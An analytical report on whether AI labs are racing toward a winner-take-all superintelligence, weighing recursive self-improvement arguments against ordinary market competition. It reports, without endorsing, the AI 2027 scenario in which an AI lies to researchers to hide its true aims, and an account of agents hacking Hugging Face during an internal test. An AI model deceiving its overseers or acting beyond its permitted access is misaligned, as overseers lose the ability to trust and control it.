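# Are AI labs racing toward a winner-take-all superintelligence? The claim and the evidence

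## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Many people in and around the AI industry believe that its leading companies are racing to build superintelligence, an AI far smarter than people, and that whoever builds it first will gain an advantage nobody else can undo. *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, spoke of a race towards self-improving superintelligence. Others see companies competing for customers and capital in the usual way, and doubt that any such advantage exists. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it believes in an industry with room for many successful firms, and not in "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". That describes the outcome OpenAI wants, which may differ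 from the one it expects.

Frontier labs are the few firms that train AI models at or near the best current level, usually listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They mostly sell access to their models. A person pays a monthly fee for a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. A business connects its own software to the model and pays for the amount of text it sends and receives. A growing share of that business use goes to agents, which are models set up to carry out long jobs such as writing and testing a program. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic-language news article, lists software teams, banks and large institutions as the main users of Anthropic's newest models. Google and Meta also run advertising businesses that were very large before their current AI work began.

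The labs also raise money as other companies do. *四位掌权者，四种命运*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, described OpenAI and Anthropic as about to list their shares and xAI as having in effect gone public through its merger with SpaceX. Google has had public shareholders for two decades.

### From human-level AI to a decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ in how much they require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires an AI to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which gave this debate much of its vocabulary, requires common sense and an ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. The choice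 of definition affects when AGI is expected to arrive. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but a few of the authors they cite maintain that AGI already exists.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people in nearly every field. News reports often include self-improvement in the definition. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, reporting a warning by Meta's chief AI officer in November 2026, defined superintelligence as an advanced AI that improves itself and far surpasses the best human minds. It is better to keep the two ideas separate, because self-improvement is one way to reach that level of ability. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research even better.

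Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, according to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good described how machines could pull ahead in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), in a passage usually dated to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Bostrom, who quoted it again in 2014,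 went beyond Good's comparison of machines with people and asked whether an explosion might put one project so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future.

Bostrom put the mechanism into a short equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here, I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it grows. O is optimization power, roughly the amount of competent design effort put into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the system itself, the project that owns it and the rest of the world, and at first people supply nearly all of it. At the crossover point, the system begins to contribute more than all other sources combined. After that, each gain in I also adds substantially to O, and Bostrom uses the phrase "strong recursive self-improvement" only for this stage.

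The outcome then depends on R. If R stays constant and the AI does all the work itself, so that O equals I, growth is exponential. If R falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential. In Bostrom's worked example of this case, a system that had been doubling its capability every 18 months takes only 7.5 months for its first doubling after the crossover, and within 17.9 months it is a thousand times as capable. But if R rises in proportion to I, growth is linear and there is no explosion. Bostrom presented the figures as illustrations and wrote that nobody had yet established how R changes in the range that matters.

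In Bostrom's terms, a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He gives an example of how a modest head start might grow into such an advantage. Suppose each project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months before the next. The leader then reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

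Having a decisive strategic advantage is different from using it. Bostrom calls a world with a single top-level decision-maker a singleton, and he treats whether an actor with such an advantage would form one as a separate question. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. It may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been able to get one, but it did not use that position to take over the world. Whether a technology gives an actor a decisive advantage also depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world can be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

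RAND, an American research institute, uses a related term, "decisive economic advantage", for a self-reinforcing lead that grows until rivals can no longer catch up economically. This term doesn't involve armies or conquest. This report uses "decisive prize" to mean the lasting, overwhelming advantage that the whole claim supposes will go to whoever builds superintelligence first.

### What winning can mean

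People who talk about the AI race seldom say what its goal is. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, named several goals in quick succession, including AGI, recursive self-improvement, talent, the best models and the best test scores. Some of these goals bring much larger rewards than others.

A lab that is first with a useful ability has a head start, or first-mover advantage. For some months, until rivals catch up, it can do a job that no rival can, so it wins customers and can charge more. The lag is the time rivals need to reach the leader's present level. The reward lasts about as long as the lag, plus whatever habit and reputation add. Bostrom compared imitation to a headwind that slows the leader and helps those behind. Many industries work this way, and a company may reasonably hurry for a reward it expects to lose in half a year.

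In a winner-take-all market, the lead lasts because being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead. Internet search is the standard example. The engine with the most users gets the most queries and clicks, which it can use to improve its results and attract more users. More users also bring in more advertising revenue, and the company that owns the engine spends part of it paying phone makers and browser companies to make that engine the default. Google has handled roughly nine out of ten searches worldwide for many years.

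Google's position also shows that market dominance falls far short of power over states. In 2024 a US federal judge ruled that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, and Google then argued over remedies in court, as any other company would. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could disregard the court. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in an online reading group on Bostrom's book (KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*). He thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its productive assets taken by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. He made an exception for very rapid jumps in capability, especially ones that took the world by surprise.

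"Winner-take-all" can mean dominance of a market or of the world, and the two are easily confused. Evidence that AI has the economics of search, with one company holding nine-tenths of sales, would not show that the company could defy a government. The claim about superintelligence requires at least an economic lead that rivals can never close, and its strongest form also requires dominance over states.

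### Four claims in one

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, took apart the argument that the United States should race China to a decisive advantage, and found four theses in it that people usually accept or reject as a bundle. The claim about companies also contains four parts, though not the same four:

1. A decisive prize exists, and a company could reach it within the years for which it is now planning.
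2. The people who run the labs believe this.
3. They are trying to win the prize.
4. They give up other things, safety included, in order to get there first.

The condition about time follows Mateusz's distinction between an AI that is possible in principle and one that a given actor can build soon enough to justify the investment. Labs today have no reason to race for a superintelligence that nobody can build before the next century.

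A lab head who sees a one-in-ten chance that the prize exists might act much like one who is certain of it, because the stake is so large. Some founders of AI labs encountered the idea early. The acknowledgements in Bostrom's book thank Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who later founded xAI. *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage's review of the book, notes that Musk recommended it enthusiastically and that Bostrom thought his ideas had gained traction at major technology companies. This shows that the three founders had encountered the argument, but not that they accepted it.

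A lab can also race defensively, meaning that it believes the winner would take all but goes fast mainly to stop someone else from winning. From outside, this can look exactly like racing to win, because the lab hires the same researchers and buys the same chips. The difference would show if rivals offered a credible agreement to slow down, which a defensive racer has reason to accept.

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a lab spends on making its models less dangerous, including any delay it accepts for that purpose. Cuts to this investment are the most visible part of the claim, but they are poor evidence for the rest of it, because companies in many industries make similar cuts just to ship a product before a competitor does. Sharma and Monalisa describe the reasoning that Coxon's account exposed, in which a company may know that its own pace is dangerous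 but keep to it because it believes its rivals would press ahead regardless. The same reasoning applies equally to a company competing only for next year's sales.

An invented case shows how some parts of the claim can be true while others are false. The chief executive of a lab called Halden is convinced that the first company to automate AI research will be impossible to catch within a year. Halden cuts its safety testing from twelve weeks to three, turns customers away to free its chips for research, and automates its research before anyone else. The automated researchers are good, but every further improvement needs more computing power, which takes years to build. Within five months two rivals have copied the method, and Halden ends up as one of several suppliers of much the same product. It believed in a decisive lead and gave up safety to pursue it, but no such lead was available.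 The model it tested for three weeks is still in use, with whatever faults the other nine weeks would have found. Mateusz argues similarly that if states cannot gain a decisive advantage, both sides may well finish worse off than they started, and that an AI might still be capable of destabilizing civilization without reliably putting either side in charge.

A winner-take-all prize can exist without a race. Suppose three companies sell customer-service assistants. Their leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction and spend their research budgets on making the assistants cheaper and more reliable. Any of them could try a method that would let a system take over its own development and, in four months, build a lead nobody could close, but none has assigned a researcher to it. There is no race, at least until one company finds the method by accident, and that company would be unprepared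 for what it had.

Lab leaders' statements are evidence of what they believe and aim for, and their labs' budgets may show whether they act on it. Neither can settle whether a winner-take-all prize exists, because that depends on AI research, computing power, markets and governments.

### Companies and states

Much of the writing on "the AI race" is about the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues, who treat the race in this sense, quote President Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) also reports Trump's emphasis on beating China. Both Rendall and colleagues and Mateusz doubt that China has been racing for superintelligence. Mateusz, writing in 2025, found that AI was one of several major priorities for China's leadership, which was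 mostly interested in specific applications.

The contest between states differs from the contest between labs because the competitors have different powers. A state has an army, can tax, and faces no court that can break it up, while a frontier lab has investors and customers and can be regulated or seized by the country it operates in. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalize any project on their territory that they thought was close to an intelligence explosion. A lab could therefore beat every other lab and then lose its project to its own government. The United States could also stay ahead of China for a decade while the lead among American labs changed every few months.

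The two also reinforce each other, since company leaders have cited China as a reason not to slow down. OpenAI describes AI development through overlapping commercial, national and human "lenses", and writes that developers must keep competing both commercially and nationally while they agree on common standards for superintelligence. This report is about whether the labs are racing one another for a decisive prize. Governments matter here mainly because they can restrain a lab or take it over, and rivalry with China matters where a lab gives it as its reason for moving fast.

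## The case that labs are racing for a decisive prize

The argument that labs are racing for a decisive prize begins with research automation. Three of its premises explain how the prize could exist, and two concern the people who run the labs:

1. An AI that can do AI research speeds up its own improvement.
2. The first lab to have such an AI pulls away from the rest.
3. A large enough lead becomes power, first in the economy and then over governments.
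4. Lab leaders believe this, or think it likely enough to act on.
5. They therefore put speed above most other goals, safety included.

No single author defends all five as applied to companies. In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must reach superintelligence before China. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario about a fictional American company. Jacob Coxon's resignation statement of September 2026 describes what he saw at OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days earlier, the philosopher Émile Torres, a longstanding critic of the industry, published a hostile account of the labs' aims. Torres wants the labs to stop and Aschenbrenner wants America to win, but both think that whoever controls superintelligence could keep power permanently.

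### How a lead would grow

OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, concentrates on AIs that are good at AI research because it wants to win "twin arms races" against China and its American competitors. Kokotajlo and his co-authors measure the speedup with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary research a company completes in one week with AI help. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 by January 2027. By then its newest model, Agent-2, is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at deciding which experiments are worth running.

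The multiplier applies only to algorithms, meaning better methods of turning computing power into ability, which the authors credit with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from using more computing power, and data centres take time to build however good the software is. Research also runs into limits. In the authors' example, human researchers have been halving the cost of training a certain model every year when AI suddenly makes research a hundred times faster. The cost then halves every 3.65 days, but it levels off after five to ten halvings in all, the same limit human researchers would have reached more slowly.

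The premise about self-improvement would therefore fail if AI did most of a lab's research but better models still arrived no faster, either because experiments had to wait for chips or because each advance was harder to find than the last. Some people at the labs think recursive self-improvement has begun. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that it was happening faster than the company had expected, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*.

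A leading lab might pull away if AI speeds up its research before it speeds up its rivals', though faster research for everyone would not by itself put one lab ahead. Suppose two labs are six months apart, and AI triples the leader's pace of research while the follower still works at ordinary speed. Over the next six months, the leader does eighteen months' worth of research, while the follower does six months' worth and reaches the point where the leader started. The follower is still six months behind by the calendar, but the gap has grown from six months of ordinary research to eighteen. The gap will keep growing if the multiplier keeps rising.

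This arithmetic alone does not make the lead permanent, because a follower on the same path reaches the same point half a year later. To keep its lead, the leader has to use that time to do something its rivals cannot undo, or to slow them down. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months could be enough. He wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion, those months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI, and that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind".

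A lab can also lengthen the delay by keeping its best work to itself. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses Agent-1 internally to speed up its research and releases it only after competitors have matched the older model it sells. *AI 2027* places these rivals three to nine months behind, and they never get to study the system that is doing the research.

Keeping such secrets may be difficult. Aschenbrenner thought that someone could explain the main ideas behind a leading model in a one-hour call, and that a thief who copied an automated researcher could start their own intelligence explosion. He was worried about Chinese spies, but an engineer who moves from one American lab to another also knows what worked at the old one. He also pointed out that Google had seemed far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later. If rivals could still catch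 up like this after one lab had automated its research, the premise that the leader pulls away would be false.

The next premise is that the lead would bring power. Aschenbrenner argued that it would bring military power, because superintelligence would compress decades of military progress into a few years. Coxon made a broader claim, expecting systems that can "hack anything, revolutionise any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". *AI 2027* has two endings. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview about later work by the scenario's authors, summarize them as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. This premise would fail if a lab got far ahead and its government could still regulate it, tax it or take it over.

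The argument depends most on the premise that the leader pulls away. If that premise is false, there is no large lead to turn into power, and lab leaders who believe in the prize are mistaken, although they may still race for it. The premise is also the hardest to check in advance, because it concerns what happens after a lab has automated most of its research. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it still warns that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. AI's own contribution to research starts to drive events in the scenario in 2027, and *AI 2027* says that year's progress might plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes.

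They have since become more cautious about dates. In November 2025 they added a note that they did not know when anyone would build AGI. When they published, 2027 was their most likely year, and their median estimates were somewhat later. They still describe the same mechanism. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world was still on track for a "really scary status quo", and he wanted development that might otherwise take a year to be spread over perhaps a decade.

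### What people at the labs believe

The premise about belief rests mainly on Coxon's account. He worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. He left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as promotion. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and a researcher does not necessarily know what the chief executive thinks.

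In his statement, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilization. People at Anthropic understood it well, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He later told *WIRED* that colleagues at Anthropic used the words "endgame" and "crunch time". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as saying that they saw the next year or two as the time when Anthropic and its competitors would "decide the fate of humanity".

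Two senior colleagues publicly supported him on the risk of extinction. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced models, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Neither statement means that the first lab to build superintelligence would win everything, since someone can expect superintelligence to be lethal and also expect several labs to build it within weeks of one another. Coxon's phrase about getting there first comes closer to a belief in a decisive prize, but he was describing other people's thinking.

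Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of *AI 2027*, told Rodriguez in an interview that many people at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind expected something like his scenario, though opinion inside the companies varied a great deal. He also said the companies were explicitly trying to build AI that is superhuman across the board. If internal plans showed that lab leaders expected several suppliers to keep selling much the same product indefinitely, that would be strong evidence against the premise about belief.

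### Wanting the prize and fearing a rival

Labs that share this belief can have opposite motives. Torres thinks they want the prize. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Truthdig), Torres argues that powerful people want above all to keep their power, and that controlling superintelligence would let them make their position permanent. As evidence, Torres cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comparing the idea of being the one to control AGI to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, though that remark could also be a warning about other people.

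Torres describes a prize bigger than a market or even a government. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the word TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, the project of remaking human beings through technology. Torres believes that Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hold such views and see superintelligence as the only way to upload human minds to computers and colonize the universe. Torres notes that Amodei has written of AI one day helping humanity transcend its physical limitations, and that Altman signed up with a company that plans to preserve his brain. Even if the plan works, Torres expects a catastrophe in which a small elite of "posthumans" replaces everyone else.

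These are stronger reasons to want superintelligence to exist than to want to own it, since someone who hopes to upload his mind could let another company build it. Torres explains the wish to own it with the claim about power, which would make finishing second worthless to people who want to stay in charge.

Coxon described the defensive version at Anthropic. The lab hurries because it thinks its rivals are less careful, even if it would prefer that everyone went slowly.

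This takes surprisingly little confidence. Let q be the chance that a rival is racing for a prize it could really win, and let d be the amount by which the lab's own speed would lower that rival's chance of success. V is how much worse the world would be if the rival won, and C is the cost of hurrying, including the added danger. Going fast looks worthwhile to the lab when

q × d × V > C

Suppose the lab sets V at 100 and C at 2, and thinks hurrying would cut the rival's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. It should then hurry if q is above 4 percent. The lab can therefore be almost sure that its rival is an ordinary software company and still conclude that it must race. This holds only if V is large, because such a slight suspicion would not justify racing if coming second were tolerable.

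The suspicion also reinforces itself. When one lab speeds up as a precaution, its rivals see it hiring researchers and buying chips, and they raise their estimates of q. Two labs could end up racing as fast as they can even though neither initially wanted the prize.

The answer also depends on C. If the lab thinks haste might get everyone killed and raises C from 2 to 30, hurrying makes sense only if q is above 60 percent. This is essentially Coxon's criticism of Anthropic. He called entering the race a "hubristic gamble" and wrote that trying to solve alignment at speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He also warned that people were using an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

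Decisions can mix the two motives. At the turning point of the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers find that their AI has been lying to them about research that could expose its true aims. The company must either press on or go back to a weaker model. China is only a few months behind, which is a defensive reason to continue. But *AI 2027*'s summary adds that the executives and defence officials making the choice stand to lose a great deal of power if they slow down.

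Defensive racers could stop only if someone could enforce an agreement between them. Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty between the United States and China fanciful. If a few months' lead is decisive, either side could win by secretly starting a crash programme, and both would know it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues take the danger of an intelligence explosion just as seriously, but in July 2026 they recommended the opposite. In their second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two countries agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, though he doubted the industry was on course to prevent a global race.

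### From states to companies

Aschenbrenner's argument is almost entirely about states. He describes a contest between an alliance of democracies and the Chinese Communist Party, and treats the labs as American assets that need better security. *AI 2027* describes races between labs and between states, but the Chinese side soon becomes a state project when the country's leader nationalizes AI research and brings the best researchers together around one company. Coxon and Torres write about the labs themselves.

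The argument applies to companies as well as states only if a lab would keep control of its AI once everyone could see its value. The lab would have to gain its advantage before its own government stepped in, or have that government's support.

A decisive lead would also have to emerge among labs that are now close together. American labs recruit from the same pool of researchers, and *AI 2027* puts them three to nine months apart. Aschenbrenner wanted the democracies to be about two years ahead so that they could use part of the lead for safety, for instance by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion. With a lead of two months, he wrote, there would be "no margin at all for safety". If that holds for labs as well, the closest race is the most dangerous, because a leader with a small lead would risk losing it by pausing when a pause was most needed.

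Companies need a different motive from states, which may race because they fear conquest. Torres attributes the labs' racing to ambition and Coxon attributes it to distrust, but a company can also race to survive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes frontier AI firms as being in "an existential race to capture market share" that distorts how they divide their research spending. "Existential" here refers to the firm's own survival, and such a race doesn't require a decisive prize.

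That makes the premise about speed hard to confirm from the outside. Coxon accused both labs of racing at the expense of safety, yet he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint. He feared that a lab under pressure to race would sooner or later "have to cut corners". The premise would fail if labs repeatedly gave up a real lead, for safety or for profit, while their rivals kept going. A more telling test is whether a lab that runs short of computing power turns paying customers away to keep its automated research going, as a lab racing for a decisive prize would.

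## The case that labs compete as ordinary companies

Frontier labs would have good reasons to hurry even if nobody could win a decisive prize. A lab that releases the best coding model in spring takes customers from the lab that led in winter. The labs need outside money for chips, and both investors and good researchers prefer a company that seems to be ahead. On this view, competition for revenue, capital, talent and market share explains what the labs do, and superintelligence is at most a distant hope or a sales pitch.

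Promises about human-level AI can also serve commercial ends. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that companies have enormous incentives to declare some near-future system to be AGI. Their valuations may rest partly on the promise of AGI, and a reputation for leading the field helps them win customers and staff.

### Why a better model may earn little

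The economic argument became widely known through a leaked Google memo. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, circulated it within the company in early April 2023, arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that protects a company's profits. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the text in May, and Fortune (2023) named Sernau as its author. Sernau had watched hobbyists adapt a leaked Meta model on their laptops, often for about $100, and he expected free models to overtake both companies. He also thought Google couldn't keep its research secret because its researchers kept leaving for competitors.

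The memo was one employee's opinion, and SemiAnalysis disagreed with it. Free models have stayed close to the leaders without overtaking them. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute that develops open models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay by Narayanan and Akash Kapur, a visiting fellow at Princeton, sets out the argument more carefully. It starts from the Bertrand paradox, the economic result that two sellers of identical products are enough to remove all the profit. Suppose two labs can each process a million tokens (the fragments of text by which labs bill) for $2, and both charge $10. Either lab could take the whole market by charging $9. The other would then do better at $8 than by selling nothing, and the undercutting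 would continue until both charged $2. At that price, each lab would cover the cost of running its model but earn nothing towards the cost of training it.

In most industries something interrupts this sequence. Narayanan and Kapur think very little does so when labs sell plain access to a model:

1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models that perform alike, and customers can see this from public tests.
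2. New methods spread quickly, so the labs also have similar costs.
3. A railway may own the only line into a town, but any lab can serve customers almost anywhere.
4. Customers can switch easily, because routing software lets a program send its requests to another provider with little extra work.
5. Labs can change their prices whenever they like, and they would struggle to keep them high by agreement, because customers could move to cheaper models just behind the frontier.

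The likely result is a thin margin on a very large investment. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that the world will spend $4 trillion to $8 trillion on AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. At a net margin of 5 percent, higher than airlines usually earn, recovering that investment within five years would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue. The upper figure is about a quarter of current annual world output.

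Narayanan and Kapur found a similar pattern in railways, electricity, telecoms and aviation, where the companies that built the infrastructure often ended up with thin margins or went bankrupt while others profited from it. This history may be a weaker guide than it seems, since their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation was the main reason that railway, electricity and telecoms companies could not keep more of the value they created. The simple Bertrand model also assumes that each firm can serve everyone who wants to buy. A lab short of chips cannot, so for now the labs can charge more than the model predicts. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to pass.

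### Why thin margins would make labs hurry

If customers leave whenever a better model appears, a lab that stops improving soon loses its income. Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote in *Three theses on AI value capture* (2026) that the labs "cannot stop and harvest". They spend whatever they earn from one model on training the next, and competitors catch up with any lab that slows down. EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, had the same problem. It spent all its scanner revenue on staying ahead and needed rescuing by 1980, a year after its chief engineer won a Nobel prize.

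Cory Doctorow, a longstanding critic of large technology companies, calls this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. As soon as one company finishes its railway, a rival opens a faster line next to it. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), he claimed that all of OpenAI's best customers moved to Anthropic almost overnight after a major update to Claude. Two days later, in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, he wrote that "scores of" them did. The second claim is more believable and is enough for his argument.

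Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the labs are also under pressure from their suppliers. Customers can switch labs, but the labs depend on a few very powerful suppliers, including Nvidia, which designs the chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Many customers would gain little from a better model. A tax authority could already use AI to look for fraud, but the law requires it to justify each decision and hear appeals, and a better model does not remove that work. If last year's model is nearly as useful to most organizations as the newest one, being first is worth less than the labs' investors suppose.

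The technology analyst Benedict Evans is more concerned with how long a lead could last. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, written in early 2026, he counted about half a dozen organizations with frontier models of roughly equal ability, which overtook one another every few weeks. He looked for anything that would make a lead grow and found nothing. Windows had a network effect, in which developers wrote programs for it because it had the users, and users bought it because it had the programs. But people who use an app built on an AI model usually neither know nor care which model it is.

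Money is a weaker barrier to competition than it appears. In May 2025 Evans said that the labs' only moat was access to capital (Nolan 2025, *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital*). By 2026 he doubted that huge spending would buy more than "a seat at the table". Rising costs might leave only a handful of labs, as they left Boeing and Airbus making large airliners. But even TSMC's near-monopoly on the most advanced chips gives it little power over the companies whose products run on them.

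Evans said he might change his mind if models kept learning from their users, because the lab with the most users could then gain a self-reinforcing lead like Google's in search. He does not discuss automated research, which could make a lead grow without any users. His argument is therefore stronger against a lead built on ChatGPT's popularity than against the lead from automated research described in *AI 2027*.

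### How labs try to keep their customers

Narayanan and Kapur see two ways a lab could avoid selling a commodity. It could gain a near-monopoly on the best models, or it could sell products that are harder to replace than the model inside them. They think the first is unlikely and consider a sudden takeoff through self-improvement highly implausible. They call the second "moving up the stack", which means shifting from selling raw model access towards selling the finished work a customer wants.

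ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, are early steps. Labs are also building AI into business software and sending engineers to redesign how their customers work. The most ambitious step is to sell an agent as a "digital worker" that a company pays for from its wage bill, which is far larger than its software budget. Narayanan and Kapur say Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is perhaps the first such product from a major AI company.

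A bank that has used one lab's agents for two years could replace the underlying model in an afternoon, but it would find it much harder to replace the agents' memory of past work, the documents they have indexed and the procedures staff have built around them. Staff may also have forgotten how to do some of the work themselves. People can become attached to a model's personality too, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users protested its removal. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan called such changes of personality "a whole new switching cost".

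Some of these advantages may not last. Large customers can refuse contracts that lock them in, and antitrust regulators can easily see such terms. OpenAI's store for customized versions of ChatGPT failed to create a network like the one Windows had. Much of the data that would tie a customer to a lab is in systems owned by older software companies. Microsoft and Google can also add AI to products that businesses already buy. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect companies that put AI to work inside organizations to capture much of the value. Narayanan and Kapur largely agree but think the labs can become such companies.

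Ordinary competition could still produce a monopoly. Derek Thompson, discussing Narayanan and Kapoor's view, notes that new technologies have normally created bubbles, winner-take-all markets and powerful monopolies. A company could dominate business AI as Google dominates search, largely because of its hold on customers. A rival with a better model would still have to persuade them to switch.

### Why power might come slowly

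Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute that a better model would lead to power over the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products and getting people to use those products. Factories needed nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to rebuild them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

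Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish power, the ability to change one's surroundings, from capability, which is how well a system performs a task. A model may be able to design a drug, but it cannot run a clinical trial unless people let it. They expect AI to automate AI research gradually, though they concede in *AGI is not a milestone* that they could be wrong and self-improvement might bring unlimited speedups in methods. Even then, they expect the wider economy to adopt the results at human speed.

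AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both the claim that AI will spread slowly and the claim that there are speed limits on its progress. Part of the disagreement is about who has to adopt the AI first. In *AI 2027*, the leading lab first uses its best system on its own research, which it can do without waiting for a hospital to approve the system or a customer to build a new factory. The history of electricity has little bearing on that stage, but it matters more for whether the lab could then turn its research into wealth or military force before others reacted.

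Companies may cut corners on safety even when there is no decisive prize. Narayanan and Kapoor point to unsafe races among steamboat operators, meatpackers and mining companies, which could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents. Regulation ended those races by making the companies pay that cost. Safety can also help a company beat its competitors. Waymo deployed its self-driving cars cautiously and became the leader in safety, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Social media turned out differently, partly because harms are much harder to trace to a particular product. On this account, a lab's caution depends on whether it expects to pay for the harm its products cause.

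Narayanan and Kapoor expected most of the risk to come from deploying AI rather than developing it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* describes how, in July 2026, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model hacked the Hugging Face platform during an internal test. Their expectation now looks less secure, because an ordinary company can cause this kind of accident before it has sold anything.

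### Why an ordinary company might warn of extinction

Lab leaders warn that the technology they are building might kill everyone on Earth. This seems odd if the labs are ordinary companies, because airlines, for example, do not say this about their next aircraft.

Warnings that AI could end the world may be good marketing. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Doctorow suspects they help persuade investors that one firm might break away from the others and collect the enormous profits every firm hopes for. The warnings also make AI sound capable of replacing workers such as accountants. Doctorow uses the term "criti-hype" for critics who repeat the industry's claims about its own power and add only that this is bad.

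Doctorow also thinks the labs want protection from competition. Companies in a Red Queen's race would all benefit from a truce, but antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to stop competing. Customers could also still turn to Chinese open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. Doctorow argues that if the government accepted superintelligence as a threat to human survival, it would have to allow the truce, and it might ban the Chinese models too. He notes that large technology companies have colluded before, for example by secretly promising not to recruit one another's engineers.

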